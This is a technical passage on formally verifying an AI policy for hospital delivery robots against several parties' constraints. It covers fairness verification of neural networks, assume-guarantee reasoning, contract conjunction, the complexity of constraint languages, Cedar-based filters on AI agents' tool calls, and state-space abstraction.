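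Kim and colleagues gain speed by approximating. Their tool uses the same network to compute a range of possible outputs for all women in part of the population and another for all men. If both ranges lead to the same decision, the whole part is fair. If the result is unclear, the tool divides that part and tries again. In their example, a hiring network has 30 possible pairs of applicants who differ only in sex. When the tool considers only interview scores of 4 and 5, it certifies 12 pairs in one step. The tool often finished in seconds on networks where Fairify reached its 30-minute limit. It can also report the proportion of inputs that it has proved fair, though a party with a veto may not accept a proof that covers only 80% of inputs.

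The more recent *NNV3* (2026) tests two income classifiers, one with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons and the other with one layer of 50. When only the protected attribute varied, the tool verified fair treatment for 87–89% of the sampled people, at an average of 0.72 to 0.78 seconds per person. Checking a thousand people would take about 13 minutes, but the result would not cover anyone outside the sample.

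These networks are tiny compared with a language model, but the hospital has only 10,000 states to check, so the policy's size affects only how long the check takes. Size becomes the main obstacle when the policy reads free text or camera images, because there are too many possible inputs to list.

The easiest way to pass is to withhold the protected attribute from the policy, because the formula then holds without any search. This isn't possible if the robots have to greet patients in their own language. It also doesn't prevent a policy from using the ward as a proxy for language. The formula wouldn't detect that, because it compares only patients who match in everything else, including the ward.

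If the network is still in training, its designers can build the constraint in. Zhang and Sun start from a network that a verifier can easily prove fair because it isn't yet accurate. They then train it with updates that provably preserve fairness, using a technique that randomises the protected attribute. The finished network needs no separate fairness check, and training takes much less computation than methods that run a verifier throughout. The hospital can't use this method because its policy is already fixed.

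## Dividing the work with assumptions and contracts

Giving each party its own check divides the requirements, but every check still covers the whole hospital. Assume-guarantee reasoning divides the system instead. The verifier proves that one component meets a constraint as long as its neighbours behave in a certain way, and then proves that they do. Large models are large because they include the combinations of their components' states, and neither proof has to explore every combination.

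### Proving a constraint in two steps

The notation ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ means that whenever component M is part of a system that satisfies assumption A, the system also satisfies P. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, give the simplest rule for two components:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

Here "true" means no assumption, and M₁ ∥ M₂ is the system in which both components run side by side. The rule is sound because M₂ takes part in every run of the combined system, so every run satisfies A by the second line and therefore P by the first.

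In the hospital, let M₁ be the robots with their policy and M₂ the controller of the automatic doors. One corridor door is just past a fire exit. A robot requests passage, waits at a distance until the controller grants it, and then drives across the exit area and through the door. If the door closed too early, the robot would stop in front of the exit, so the fire officer's constraint depends on the door controller. A suitable assumption is that once the controller has granted passage, it keeps the door open until the robot signals that it is through. The first check shows that the robots never block the exit if this assumption holds, and the second shows that the controller satisfies the assumption whatever the robots do.

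Suppose the hospital's 10,000 states are all the combinations of the robots' 500 states and the door controller's 20. A monitor for the assumption needs two states, "passage granted" and "not granted". The first check then covers at most 500 × 2 = 1,000 combinations and the second at most 20 × 2 = 40. If the assumption needed 20 states, the first check alone would be as large as the original problem. This happens if the verifier uses M₂ itself as the assumption, which always works but doesn't make the problem any smaller.

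The saving can be larger for the privacy officer, whose constraint may require comparing 100 million pairs of states. The assumption here could be that the controller's answers are the same in both runs as long as the robots' requests have been the same. This monitor also needs only two states, so the checks cover at most 500² × 2 + 20² × 2 = 500,800 combinations.

Having many parties still adds verification work after the system is divided. The insurer's constraint depends on the floor sensors rather than the doors, so it needs a different assumption and two checks of its own.

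### When each proof relies on the other

In the rule above, the controller meets its guarantee without assuming anything about the robots. Real components often depend on each other, but proving ⟨B⟩ M₁ ⟨A⟩ and ⟨A⟩ M₂ ⟨B⟩ is not enough to conclude that A and B both hold. Suppose a robot drives up to the lift only after the door has opened, and the lift opens its door only after a robot has driven up. We can prove that the robot eventually drives up if the door eventually opens, and that the door eventually opens if the robot eventually drives up. But the robot and the lift wait for each other forever, so the medicine never arrives.

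Constraints with "always" can fail in the same way if the components react to each other within a single step. Suppose each of two robots exceeds the speed limit in exactly the steps in which the other does. Each stays within the limit if the other does, but both can still speed in the same step.

A delay repairs the argument for "always" constraints. Both promises must hold at the start without any assumption. After that, if M₂ has kept its promise up to step *k*, M₁ must keep its own up to step *k* + 1, and vice versa. If either promise were ever broken, there would be a first step at which that happened. Both promises would have held until then, so the two proofs rule this out. *Decomposing Formal Specifications Into Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design* compares several versions of such stepwise promises. The only version that avoids circular dependence requires the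 delay and also requires that a component's output at each step not depend on what the others do in that step. The delay doesn't help with the lift, because a run that breaks an "eventually" promise has no first step at which it does so.

Another repair is to make sure that the circle starts somewhere. Păsăreanu and colleagues use a rule that comes to this for two components:

1. ⟨A₁⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨A₂⟩ M₂ ⟨A₁⟩
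3. ⟨true⟩ M₁ ⟨A₂⟩
4. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

M₁ appears twice, but in the third line it must satisfy its guarantee without any assumptions. For the lift, that line would require the robot to drive up whether or not the door opens. The check would fail, and the engineers would find the deadlock.

### Assumptions that hold with some probability

The patients' constraint allows one late delivery in a hundred, so the assumptions behind it can allow some failures too. Etessami and colleagues write ⟨φ₁⟩≥r₁ M ⟨φ₂⟩≥r₂ for the statement that if the input to M satisfies φ₁ with probability at least r₁, then its output satisfies φ₂ with probability at least r₂. Such statements form a chain when the output of M₁ is the input of M₂:

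1. ⟨φ₁⟩≥r₁ M₁ ⟨φ₂⟩≥r₂
2. ⟨φ₂⟩≥r₂ M₂ ⟨φ₃⟩≥r₃
3. Therefore ⟨φ₁⟩≥r₁ M₁ ▷ M₂ ⟨φ₃⟩≥r₃

The symbol ▷ means that M₁ controls M₂ through its output. Let M₁ be the dispatch software and M₂ the robots. If the software passes on an urgent request at once, the robots deliver within ten steps with probability 0.997. If it is late, that probability falls to 0.4. Assume the software is on time with probability at least 0.995. In the worst case, the probability of delivery within ten steps is then 0.995 × 0.997 + 0.005 × 0.4, or about 0.994, which meets the patients' requirement. If the software were on time with probability 0.98, the result would be about 0.985, which is too low.

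To check the second line of the rule, the verifier has to ask in a single query whether any inputs give φ₂ a probability of at least r₂ and φ₃ a probability below r₃. The line holds exactly when the answer is no. Two separate queries about the robots can't settle this. They would show that, over all conceivable dispatch software, the lowest probability of being on time is 0 and the lowest probability of delivery is 0.4, but not whether deliveries can fail too often while the software is usually on time.

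When the verifier looks at the robots alone, the dispatch software's behaviour is left open, so the verifier must again search over strategies with several objectives, even though the policy is fixed. The worst strategy may need memory and randomness, for instance to delay a random 0.5% of requests. Etessami and colleagues solve the problem with linear programming in time polynomial in the size of the model. For formulas in linear temporal logic, the time is doubly exponential in the size of the query in the worst case, as it is with a single objective.

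In practice, nobody knows the probability of a late request to three decimal places. Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, extend the rules to models whose probabilities are not known exactly. Their basic example has three components, and the chain of statements is:

- The sender has a collision with probability below 0.1.
- If that is so, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8.
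- If that is so, the receiver gets it with probability at least 0.7.

The conclusion, that the message arrives with probability at least 0.7, doesn't require anyone to build the combined model.

Parameters can express uncertainty as unknown but fixed numbers, such as a sensor's failure rate. The 2025 conference version of the work covers this case. The rule gives a guarantee for all parameter values at which both premises hold, but the guarantee may also hold at other values. In one example, the premises cover a parameter only up to 0.1, while an analysis of the whole system shows that the guarantee holds up to at least 1/9. Under another rule, if raising a parameter never lowers the result for either component, it never lowers the result for the combined system, so the verifier only needs to check the parameter's lowest value.

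The 2026 version adds models in which a probability can take a different value within some range at every step. For these models, the rules work only if the current probability is allowed to depend on everything that has happened so far, and any mixture of two permitted probability distributions is also permitted. Even then, combining two components can produce a set of distributions that lacks some mixtures, so Mertens and colleagues define a new way of combining them that includes the missing mixtures. They also show that the ordinary rules do not carry over directly to a common shortcut, which keeps only a lower and an upper bound for each probability in the combined system. The hospital's engineers would have to watch for this, since they are likely to have estimates such as "between 1% and 3% of requests are late". The results are theoretical and don't show how much time the rules save.

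### Contracts for components and contracts from parties

A contract (A, G) pairs an assumption A with a guarantee G. If we treat A, G and a component M as sets of runs, M satisfies the contract when M ∩ A ⊆ G, meaning that every run of M that meets the assumption also meets the guarantee. Contracts can be combined in two ways, and it is easy to use the wrong one.

Composition combines the contracts of different components. The robots' contract might assume that the lift arrives within three steps and guarantee delivery within ten. The lift's contract assumes that the power is on and guarantees arrival within three steps. The lift's guarantee satisfies the robots' assumption, so the combined contract guarantees delivery within ten steps and assumes only that the power is on.

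Conjunction combines several parties' contracts for the same component, as when the hospital's five parties all make demands on the same robots. The robots have to meet each contract's guarantee whenever that contract's assumption holds.

The formula for conjunction requires saturated contracts. A contract is saturated if its guarantee already includes every run outside the assumption. Any contract can be put in this form by replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of runs that violate the assumption. This does not change which components satisfy it. For two saturated contracts,

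(A₁, G₁) ∧ (A₂, G₂) = (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂).

The assumptions are joined because the component has something to deliver as soon as either party's assumption holds.

An example shows what goes wrong without saturation. The insurer requires that if the floor is wet, a robot moves at most one square per step. The pharmacy joins the other parties and requires that if the floor is dry, a robot moves at least two squares per step.

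| Floor and speed | Insurer's contract | Pharmacy's contract | Conjunction without saturation | Conjunction with saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet, one square | Met | Does not apply | Violated | Met |
| Wet, two squares | Violated | Does not apply | Violated | Violated |
| Dry, one square | Does not apply | Violated | Violated | Violated |
| Dry, two squares | Does not apply | Met | Violated | Met |

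Without saturation, the joint assumption is "wet or dry", which is always true, and the joint guarantee is "at most one square and at least two". No robot can meet that guarantee, so the verifier would reject a policy that satisfies both parties. After saturation, the insurer's guarantee becomes "dry, or at most one square" and the pharmacy's becomes "wet, or at least two squares". Their intersection requires at most one square when it is wet and at least two when it is dry, as both parties intended.

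Intersecting the assumptions causes the opposite error. No floor is both wet and dry, so the combined contract would never apply, and a robot that speeds across wet floors would pass.

When the policy is fixed, one check per party is enough, so the verifier doesn't need the combined contract. The hospital would need the combined contract to order new robots, because the supplier has to know everything the robots must do and under what conditions.

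### What it costs to find an assumption

For a long time engineers wrote assumptions by hand, which according to Păsăreanu and colleagues limited the practical use of the method. Their tool finds them with a learning algorithm called L*. For the robots and the fire officer's constraint, it works like this:

1. The tool tries out short sequences of door actions and checks for each whether the robots could block the exit. From the answers it builds a small automaton as its first guess at the assumption.
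2. It checks whether the robots meet the constraint under this assumption. If they don't, the counterexample shows what the guess wrongly allows, and the tool corrects it.
3. It checks whether the door controller satisfies the assumption. If not, the tool replays the offending sequence with the robots. If they block the exit, the constraint really is violated. If they don't, the assumption was too strict, and the tool relaxes it.

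The search always ends, because it eventually reaches the weakest assumption, if it doesn't end before then. The weakest assumption permits everything the controller could safely do. If it has *n* states, the tool makes at most *n* − 1 wrong guesses. The number of sequences to try grows in proportion to *kn*² + *n* log *m*, where *k* is the number of actions at the interface and *m* is the length of the longest counterexample. With 10 actions and 100 states, the first term is 100,000, and each sequence requires a small verification run.

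A smaller interface therefore helps a great deal. In one of the paper's examples, a server lets two clients take turns using a resource. The tool learns an assumption with eight states when it uses all eight shared actions, but three states are enough when it uses only the four actions for granting and cancelling a reservation. This reduces *kn*² from 512 to 36. The tool starts with the actions in the constraint and adds others only when a false alarm shows they are needed. Each party's constraint has its own weakest assumption, so the search generally starts again for every party.

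### Does dividing the system save work?

In the most systematic study, *Breaking up is hard to do*, Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) took a set of systems and properties and tried every way of dividing each system into two parts. They learned the assumptions automatically, used two different verifiers and made the systems larger by adding more copies of repeated tasks. Dividing a system let them verify a larger version than checking it whole in only a few cases, and even then the version was only a few sizes larger. Because they tried every two-way division, a poor choice of division can't explain the result, and an engineer who has to guess a good one would probably do worse.

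Păsăreanu and colleagues give a more favourable account of an earlier version of this study, which covered 13 properties of two systems. For most of them, learning did better than checking the whole system, and the assumptions had a single state. For their own experiments, they deliberately chose some of the harder properties and added two models from NASA projects. These are some of the results, with a limit of 30 minutes and one gigabyte of memory:

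| System | Size | Whole system | Divided into all its components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol station | 5 customers | 0.8 s | 47 s |
| User interface, first property | 5 display modules | 1.2 s | 6.6 s |
| User interface, second property | 5 display modules | 1.5 s | Not finished |
| Mars rover software | 4 users | 1.5 s | 14 s |
| Mars rover software | 5 users | 28 s | 35 s |
| Mars rover software | 6 users | Out of memory | 92 s |

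Checking the whole system at once was faster than dividing the check, wherever the whole-system check finished. But for the rover software, going from four to five users made the whole-system check 19 times slower and the divided check less than three times slower. As a result, only the divided check succeeded with six users. It used 47 megabytes of memory, and its assumption had at most 14 states.

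The choice of division greatly affected verification time, and no simple rule predicted which was better. Verifying the rover software with four users took 20 minutes when it was divided into two parts, but 14 seconds when it was divided into all its components. For the second property of the user interface with five display modules, verification took 18 seconds with the two-part division and didn't finish in half an hour with the full division.

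In *Recomposition*, Dardik, Porter and Kang (2024) start from this problem. Their tool splits a system into small pieces, then joins some of them into larger ones before checking. It works without assumptions, beginning with the piece the property is about and adding the others one at a time, simplifying each, until a violation is no longer possible. If this happens early, it can skip the remaining pieces. For a protocol in which nine databases agree whether to commit a transaction, the standard verifier TLC examined 10.3 million states in 9 minutes 41 seconds, while the new tool needed at most 145,176 states and 19 seconds. With ten databases, the new tool finished in 68 seconds, and TLC reached the ten-minute limit.

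The results are more mixed over all 33 benchmarks. The new tool solved 29 with groupings chosen by hand, and TLC solved 24. Each was faster on 14, and they tied on five. These times don't include the work of choosing the groupings. To automate the choice, Dardik and colleagues ran four strategies in parallel, including giving the whole system to TLC. Together they solved 32 benchmarks, and giving TLC the whole system was fastest on 18 of them. The gains came mainly from the systems with the most pieces. With hand-picked groupings, the new tool was faster than TLC on all 11 benchmarks that split into at least four pieces.

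Like the systems that gained most, a hospital has many components, such as doors, lifts, floor sensors and dispatch software. The AI policy is harder to divide. If it is a neural network, it has to stay in one piece, because its layers have no separate tasks to write contracts for. The robots can't be separate components either, because one policy steers them all. On a map of 100 squares, adding a third robot raises the number of combinations of positions from 10,000 to a million, and a contract for the doors doesn't reduce that number. If the robots each ran their own copy of the policy and saw only their own surroundings, they could be separate components with the same contract, which the verifier could check just once.

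## How the constraint language limits the cost

Dividing the system makes the model smaller, but checking time also depends on the constraint, especially the formal language its author chose. In some languages, any constraint of reasonable length is quick to check on the hospital's 10,000 states, but in others a one-line constraint could take years.

### What the complexity classes mean

Complexity theory describes how work grows with the size of the input. Under linear growth, doubling the input doubles the work. Linear growth is one kind of polynomial growth. Another is quadratic growth, where doubling the input quadruples the work. Under exponential growth, each extra symbol can double the work, so ten more symbols can multiply it by about a thousand.

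If the answer to an NP-complete problem is yes, there is short evidence that a computer can check quickly, but every known method for finding that evidence can take exponential time. A PSPACE-complete problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, but solving it may still take exponential time, and a yes answer may have no short evidence. "Complete" means that a program can quickly translate every other problem in the class into this one, so a fast method for one complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

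These are worst-case results. No known method is fast on every input, but the hospital's constraints may not be among the slow ones. For example, checking a HyperLTL constraint with one quantifier alternation is PSPACE-complete, yet tools decide most of the published benchmarks.

### Six languages compared

A constraint in linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the tree of possible futures, so it can require that the robot can still reach the charging station from every state. LTL can't express that requirement, but it can express "from some point on, the robot stays parked", which CTL can't. The patients' constraint is written in PCTL, which adds probabilities to CTL.

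For a model with *N* states and *M* transitions and a constraint of length *L*, the *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (2012) gives checking times proportional to (*N* + *M*) · *L* for CTL and (*N* + *M*) · 2^*L* for LTL. *Model checking* (2019) credits Clarke, Emerson and Sistla with the polynomial bound for CTL, and Sistla and Clarke with the proof that LTL checking is PSPACE-complete. *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016) credits Lichtenstein and Pnueli with the LTL method that takes time linear in the model's size. For Markov chains, the standard results are Hansson and Jonsson's for PCTL and Courcoubetis and Yannakakis's for LTL. The theorem on neural networks is from *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

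| Language | Growth with the model | Growth with the constraint | Source of the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple invariants ("always *p*") | Linear | Linear | Special case of CTL |
| CTL | Linear | Linear | Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986 |
| LTL | Linear | Exponential (PSPACE-complete) | Sistla and Clarke, 1985; Lichtenstein and Pnueli, 1985 |
| PCTL on Markov chains | Polynomial | Linear in the length and in the largest step limit | Hansson and Jonsson, 1994 |
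| LTL on Markov chains | Polynomial | Exponential | Courcoubetis and Yannakakis, 1995 |
| Input-output constraints on neural networks | NP-complete, even with one layer | Hard even for simple constraints | *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* |

Checking a PCTL requirement with a step limit takes one round of arithmetic per step. "Within ten steps" therefore takes ten rounds, and "within 1,000 steps" takes a thousand, even though the requirement is only two digits longer.

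Checking a CTL constraint of length 10 against a model with 10,000 states and 30,000 transitions takes around 400,000 steps, and one of length 40 takes 1.6 million. For LTL, the bound is 41 million steps at length 10, 42 billion at length 20 and 4.4 × 10¹⁶ at length 40. At 100 million steps a second, those LTL bounds correspond to less than a second, seven minutes and fourteen years. Constraint length matters here because a conjunction of many parties' constraints isn't short. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) points out that constraints usually are short, which leaves the size of the model as the main concern in those cases.

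Suppose nineteen parties write CTL constraints of length 10 and one party writes an LTL constraint of length 20. If the verifier checks each constraint separately, the nineteen CTL checks take 7.6 million steps in total and finish within a tenth of a second. Only the LTL party waits seven minutes. Combining all twenty constraints into one formula requires CTL\*, which contains both CTL and LTL and takes time exponential in the formula's length to check. The combined formula has a length of at least 210, so checking it could take on the order of 2²¹⁰ steps, a 64-digit number. A good verifier would avoid most of this work by splitting the formula back into its parts. But if it reports only on the conjunction and the policy satisfies every constraint, all twenty parties still have to wait for the LTL check to finish.

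Limiting the vocabulary doesn't prevent such cases. *On complexity of propositional Linear-time Temporal Logic with finitely many variables* (Rybakov and Shkatov, 2017) gives a new proof that LTL checking is PSPACE-complete even if formulas can mention only one fact. If a hospital let the parties' constraints mention only whether an exit is blocked, the worst case would be the same. Preventing it requires limiting the length or form of the constraints.

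### Constraints on a network's inputs and outputs

If a neural network has too many possible inputs to list, the verifier has to reason about the network itself. A typical constraint requires the speed command to be below walking pace whenever the distance sensor reads less than one metre. To refute it, the verifier must find an input with a reading below one metre for which the network commands walking pace or faster.

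This search is NP-complete. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) reports that earlier proofs of this were flawed, although the claim was right. The difficulty comes from the number of on-off patterns of the ReLU neurons. Once the verifier fixes one pattern, the network is a linear function and finding an input is easy.

Narrow networks are no easier to verify in the worst case. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is still NP-complete when every layer has only four neurons. The paper also shows that a network of width four can carry out any computation if its output is fed back in as the next input for an unlimited number of rounds. No program can therefore decide in every case whether such a network will ever produce a forbidden output. With a fixed limit on the rounds, the problem is NP-complete again.

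A simpler constraint language wouldn't remove this difficulty, which comes from the network that all the parties share. The verifier has to search that network again for each new party. The hospital avoids the problem only because its verifier can list all 10,000 states.

### Restricting what the parties may write

Restricting the language can make temporal constraints much easier to verify. One option is to offer specification patterns, templates such as "whenever … happens, … follows". If the blanks take only simple conditions, the formula has a fixed length. At length 6, the exponential factor is at most 64, whoever fills in the blanks. Another option is a bounded horizon, which replaces "eventually" with "within *k* steps". A monitor then needs little more than a counter, although a large *k* requires a large counter.

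GR(1), or "generalized reactivity of rank 1", is a fragment of LTL with formulas of the form

(GF *p*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *p*ₘ) → (GF *q*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *q*ₙ),

where GF means "again and again, forever". For example, if the lift keeps arriving and the corridors keep clearing, then the robots keep visiting every ward. In *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011) show how to construct a controller from such a formula in a number of steps proportional to *mnN*², where each step handles a whole set of states. For full LTL, construction takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) combines the fragment with specification patterns to build two controllers for a Lego robot.

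With 20 wards, adding a guarantee for a 21st raises the bound for construction by 5%. If that ward also needs a monitor with two states, *N* can double, which quadruples the bound. Twenty such monitors could multiply *N* by about a million, and Bloem and colleagues warn of this exponential growth.

The hospital's policy already exists, so GR(1) helps much less than it would in synthesis. Checking an LTL constraint already takes time linear in the size of the model and doesn't need the doubly exponential construction used in synthesis. For GR(1), the verifier can take each guarantee in turn, delete the states in which it holds, and look for a reachable loop among the remaining states that satisfies every assumption somewhere along the way. Any such loop is a violation. Twenty guarantees take about twenty searches of the graph. This removes the exponential factor for long constraints, but short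 LTL constraints are already quick to check.

The main argument against restricting the language is that it rules out some legitimate demands. The privacy officer's constraint compares two runs, so no language in the table can express it, except in special cases where the policy never receives the patient's identity. GR(1) can't express even some ordinary demands. Suppose each ward requires that if it keeps asking for linen, it keeps getting linen. Each demand fits GR(1) on its own, but the conjunction for several wards is a Streett condition, which Bloem and colleagues say GR(1) can't express. The wards would have to ask for something stronger, such as a delivery after every request. Maderbacher, Windisch and Bloem, in *Synthesis from Infinite-State Generalized Reactivity(1) Specifications*, call GR(1) a good compromise between expressiveness and performance, but they have to extend it with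 an SMT solver to handle systems that work with integers or real numbers.

A party that can't express its requirement in a restricted constraint language has to drop it or write an approximation, and the proof then covers only the approximation. If the policy is fixed and each party's requirements are checked separately, the other parties don't have to wait for a slow check, so restricting the language to protect them from one seems hard to justify. The restriction is easier to justify if the parties want one joint analysis, or if someone still has to construct the policy.

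### Cedar, a language designed for analysis

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, made this trade-off deliberately in Cedar, its language for access policies. A Cedar access policy is a set of rules, each of which permits or forbids certain requests. Cedar allows a request if at least one "permit" rule matches it and no "forbid" rule does, so any party that can write a "forbid" rule has a veto, as in the hospital.

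*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language designed without general loops or side effects. It can multiply an unknown number by a constant but not by another unknown number, and it limits searches to membership in sets and groups. A decision depends only on the current request and the data supplied with it, so the order of the rules doesn't matter.

The analysis tool compares two versions of an access policy by translating both into a formula and using an SMT solver to look for a request that only one version allows. The translation is sound and complete, so the tool misses no difference and raises no false alarm. It is also decidable, meaning that some procedure always reaches an answer.

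Groups made it difficult to keep Cedar's analysis decidable. If team A belongs to team B, then B can't belong to A, and a solver without this rule will report impossible requests as counterexamples. Stating the rule for all teams requires a "for all" in the formula, which makes the problem undecidable. Cedar's translation states it only for the finitely many users, teams and resources that the rules under analysis can refer to. Cutler and colleagues prove that this is enough.

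In tests on three example applications, the policy language Cedar had a median decision time of 4 to 5 microseconds in one application and about 11 in another. Comparing two versions of the rules took 75 milliseconds on average when the versions were equivalent. Rego, a more expressive language, took 43 to 81 times as long per decision. It is based on Datalog, for which no program can decide in general whether two sets of rules are equivalent. The comparison times don't show how Cedar scales with the number of policy authors, and decidable problems can still be slow to solve in the worst case. For example, AWS's Zelkova tool, which analyses an older access-policy language, has to solve a PSPACE-complete problem.

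AWS now uses Cedar to limit AI agents. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025) announced a filter that checks every tool call (an agent's request to run an outside program) before it takes effect. The filter became generally available in March 2026 (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Users can describe rules in ordinary language, and a language model translates them into Cedar.

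When someone attaches rules to the filter, the service analyses the whole set and rejects it if it finds a logical error. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes one rule that permits refunds under $100 for gold customers and another that forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. The first rule can never take effect because the second forbids every refund it permits, a conflict that two departments writing rules separately could easily overlook.

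NVIDIA is adopting Cedar for OpenShell, its software for confining agents. *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) gives decidable comparison as one reason. In December 2026, AWS launched Greenlight. *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes it as using automated reasoning to block tool calls that violate a company's rules.

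These filters block forbidden requests whatever the agent tries, without verifying its policy, so the size of its neural network doesn't affect the analysis. In the hospital, a filter could enforce the insurer's speed limit if every speed command passed through it and the floor sensors were reliable. It couldn't enforce the patients' deadline, because blocking an action doesn't deliver any medicine.

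Cedar also can't express rules about what an agent did earlier. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* describes an agent whose orders each fall below the approval threshold but together exceed the budget. In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can count past actions, add up amounts or require an earlier approval. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) reports that Cedar's formal analysis can't be used on a set of rules with such conditions, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

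The new rules are also easier to get wrong. In one of AWS's examples, three transfers of $2,000 arrive at the same time under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, but changing one word makes it add up requests instead, which blocks the third.

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, each engine in AWS's service can hold at most 25 history rules, so thirty parties with one rule each would exceed the quota. Each rule can use at most three history operators and a window of at most 24 hours. The history also covers only one session, so "at most three doses a day" becomes "at most three doses per session".

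One party's history rule can thus prevent all the others from analyzing the combined set. If every history rule only forbids requests, part of the analysis is still possible. Such rules can only take permissions away, so anything that the plain Cedar rules never allow will still be blocked. This reasoning fails if even one history rule permits something.

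## How much detail the world model must carry

The world model has to include everything the parties' constraints refer to. The fire officer's constraint is about blocked exits, so a model built only for that constraint could omit which drawer the medicine is in. Leaving out such details is called abstraction. The verifier merges states that differ only in ways that don't matter to the constraints, then searches the resulting classes instead of the original states.

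### Merging states

A verifier can safely merge two states if no constraint distinguishes them, now or later. "Now" concerns labels, which are the yes-or-no facts that constraints mention, such as "an exit is blocked". "Later" concerns where the system can go next. Katoen, Kemna and colleagues, in *Bisimulation Minimisation Mostly Speeds Up Probabilistic Model Checking*, give the exact condition for Markov chains. A division of the states into classes is a bisimulation if any two states *s* and *t* in the same class have the same labels and

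P(*s*, *C*) = P(*t*, *C*) for every class *C*,

where P(*s*, *C*) is the probability of moving from *s* into *C* in one step. A PCTL constraint, such as the patients', then holds in a state exactly when it holds in that state's class.

An algorithm called partition refinement finds the largest possible classes. Suppose a draft policy sometimes lets a robot approach an exit too fast to stop, and the only label is "an exit is blocked":

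1. The verifier puts all states with a blocked exit in one class and all other states in another.
2. It looks for states in the same class that have different probabilities of moving into some class. A robot at full speed next to an exit will block it in the next step and a parked robot won't, so the verifier separates those states.
3. It now has more classes to compare against. Some states can lead to a robot at full speed next to an exit and others can't, so it separates those too.
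4. It stops when no class needs splitting.

The standard merging algorithm takes on the order of *m* log *n* steps in the worst case for a model with *n* states and *m* transitions. *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) proves that algorithms of this type can't do much better in general. For the hospital's 10,000 states and 30,000 transitions, this is about 400,000 steps, while checking the patients' constraint directly takes 300,000 multiplications. Merging first would make more sense if the deadline were 1,000 steps, because the direct check would then take 30 million multiplications.

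Merging states is wasted effort for a simple "always" constraint. If the corrected policy never blocks an exit, all reachable states have the same label and end up in a single class. But the verifier has to visit every reachable state to establish this, and by then it has already checked the constraint. Katoen and colleagues cite experiments by Fisler and Vardi on non-probabilistic constraints, where merging and then checking took significantly longer than checking the original model. In most of their own experiments on Markov chains, merging first was faster.

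Dehnert, Katoen and Parker point out that merging algorithms typically need the entire reachable state space before they can start. The verifier must therefore run the AI policy in all 10,000 states before it can merge any of them, which takes a long time if the policy is slow.

### How the parties' vocabularies combine

States that differ on any label can't be merged. Suppose each of the five parties uses two labels of its own. A model for one party starts with at most 2² = 4 classes, so five separate models start with at most 20 in total. A single model for all five parties must keep track of all ten labels, so it can start with as many as 2¹⁰ = 1,024 classes before the transitions split them further. A sixth party with two more labels raises that limit to 4,096. In practice many combinations of labels never occur, and there can't be more classes than states, but if the two numbers are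 equal, merging hasn't made the model any smaller.

Katoen and colleagues measured this effect. One of their models has 15 stations that take turns being served, and 737,280 states. When they kept all the labels, no two states could be merged. Finding the probability that station 1 is served before any other required only 45 classes of merged states, and merging and checking together took 0.58 seconds instead of 32. The stations are alike, so computing the same probability for each station would require 15 small models with 675 classes in total.

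Another model describes five processes competing for a shared resource. Merging reduced its 308,800 states to 18,501 classes with all labels and to 2,159 for a single property. Merging with all labels took 2.9 seconds, more than three times as long as checking the original model. With six processes, merging with all labels hadn't finished after nearly three hours, while merging for the single property took seven seconds.

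A shared model can still be small if the system is symmetrical enough. A file-sharing model with 1,048,576 states shrank to 792 classes with all labels kept, probably because its clients were interchangeable. A hospital has less symmetry, since its wards and exits differ. The privacy officer's constraint also refers to the doors, the people, the requests and everything visible about the robots, so it alone could prevent most merges in a shared model.

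### The cone of influence

A verifier can also leave out whole parts of the model. *Boosting Verification Scalability via Structural Grouping and Semantic Partitioning of Properties* (Dureja, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2019) describes how this works for circuits. The verifier traces every connection backwards from a property, and the parts it reaches are the property's cone of influence. Nothing outside the cone can affect the property, so the verifier can delete the rest without changing the result.

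Suppose a more detailed hospital model has 40 yes-or-no variables, and the robots follow a fixed timetable without looking at their surroundings. Six variables describe the robots' positions and speeds, and all five constraints depend on them. Each constraint also depends on six variables of its own:

| Party | Other variables in the cone |
|---|---|
| Fire officer | Which exits are in use |
| Staff | Which rooms have people in them |
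| Patients | Which requests are open |
| Privacy officer | Who the patients are and what the robots' screens show |
| Insurer | Which floors are wet |

The privacy officer's cone is small here because the robots don't react to their surroundings. Each cone has 12 variables and at most 2¹² = 4,096 combinations of values. Together the cones contain 6 + 5 × 6 = 36 of the 40 variables, with up to 2³⁶ combinations, or about 69 billion. Comparing two runs for the privacy officer involves at most 17 million pairs of combinations in a model of that cone alone, but up to 5 × 10²¹ in a model of all the cones.

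According to Dureja and colleagues, verifying a set of properties often takes time exponential in the size of their collective cone. If the hospital follows this pattern, a party that brings six new variables multiplies the work of a joint check by 64. With separate checks, that party adds one search of 4,096 combinations. Some tools therefore check constraints together only if their cones are similar.

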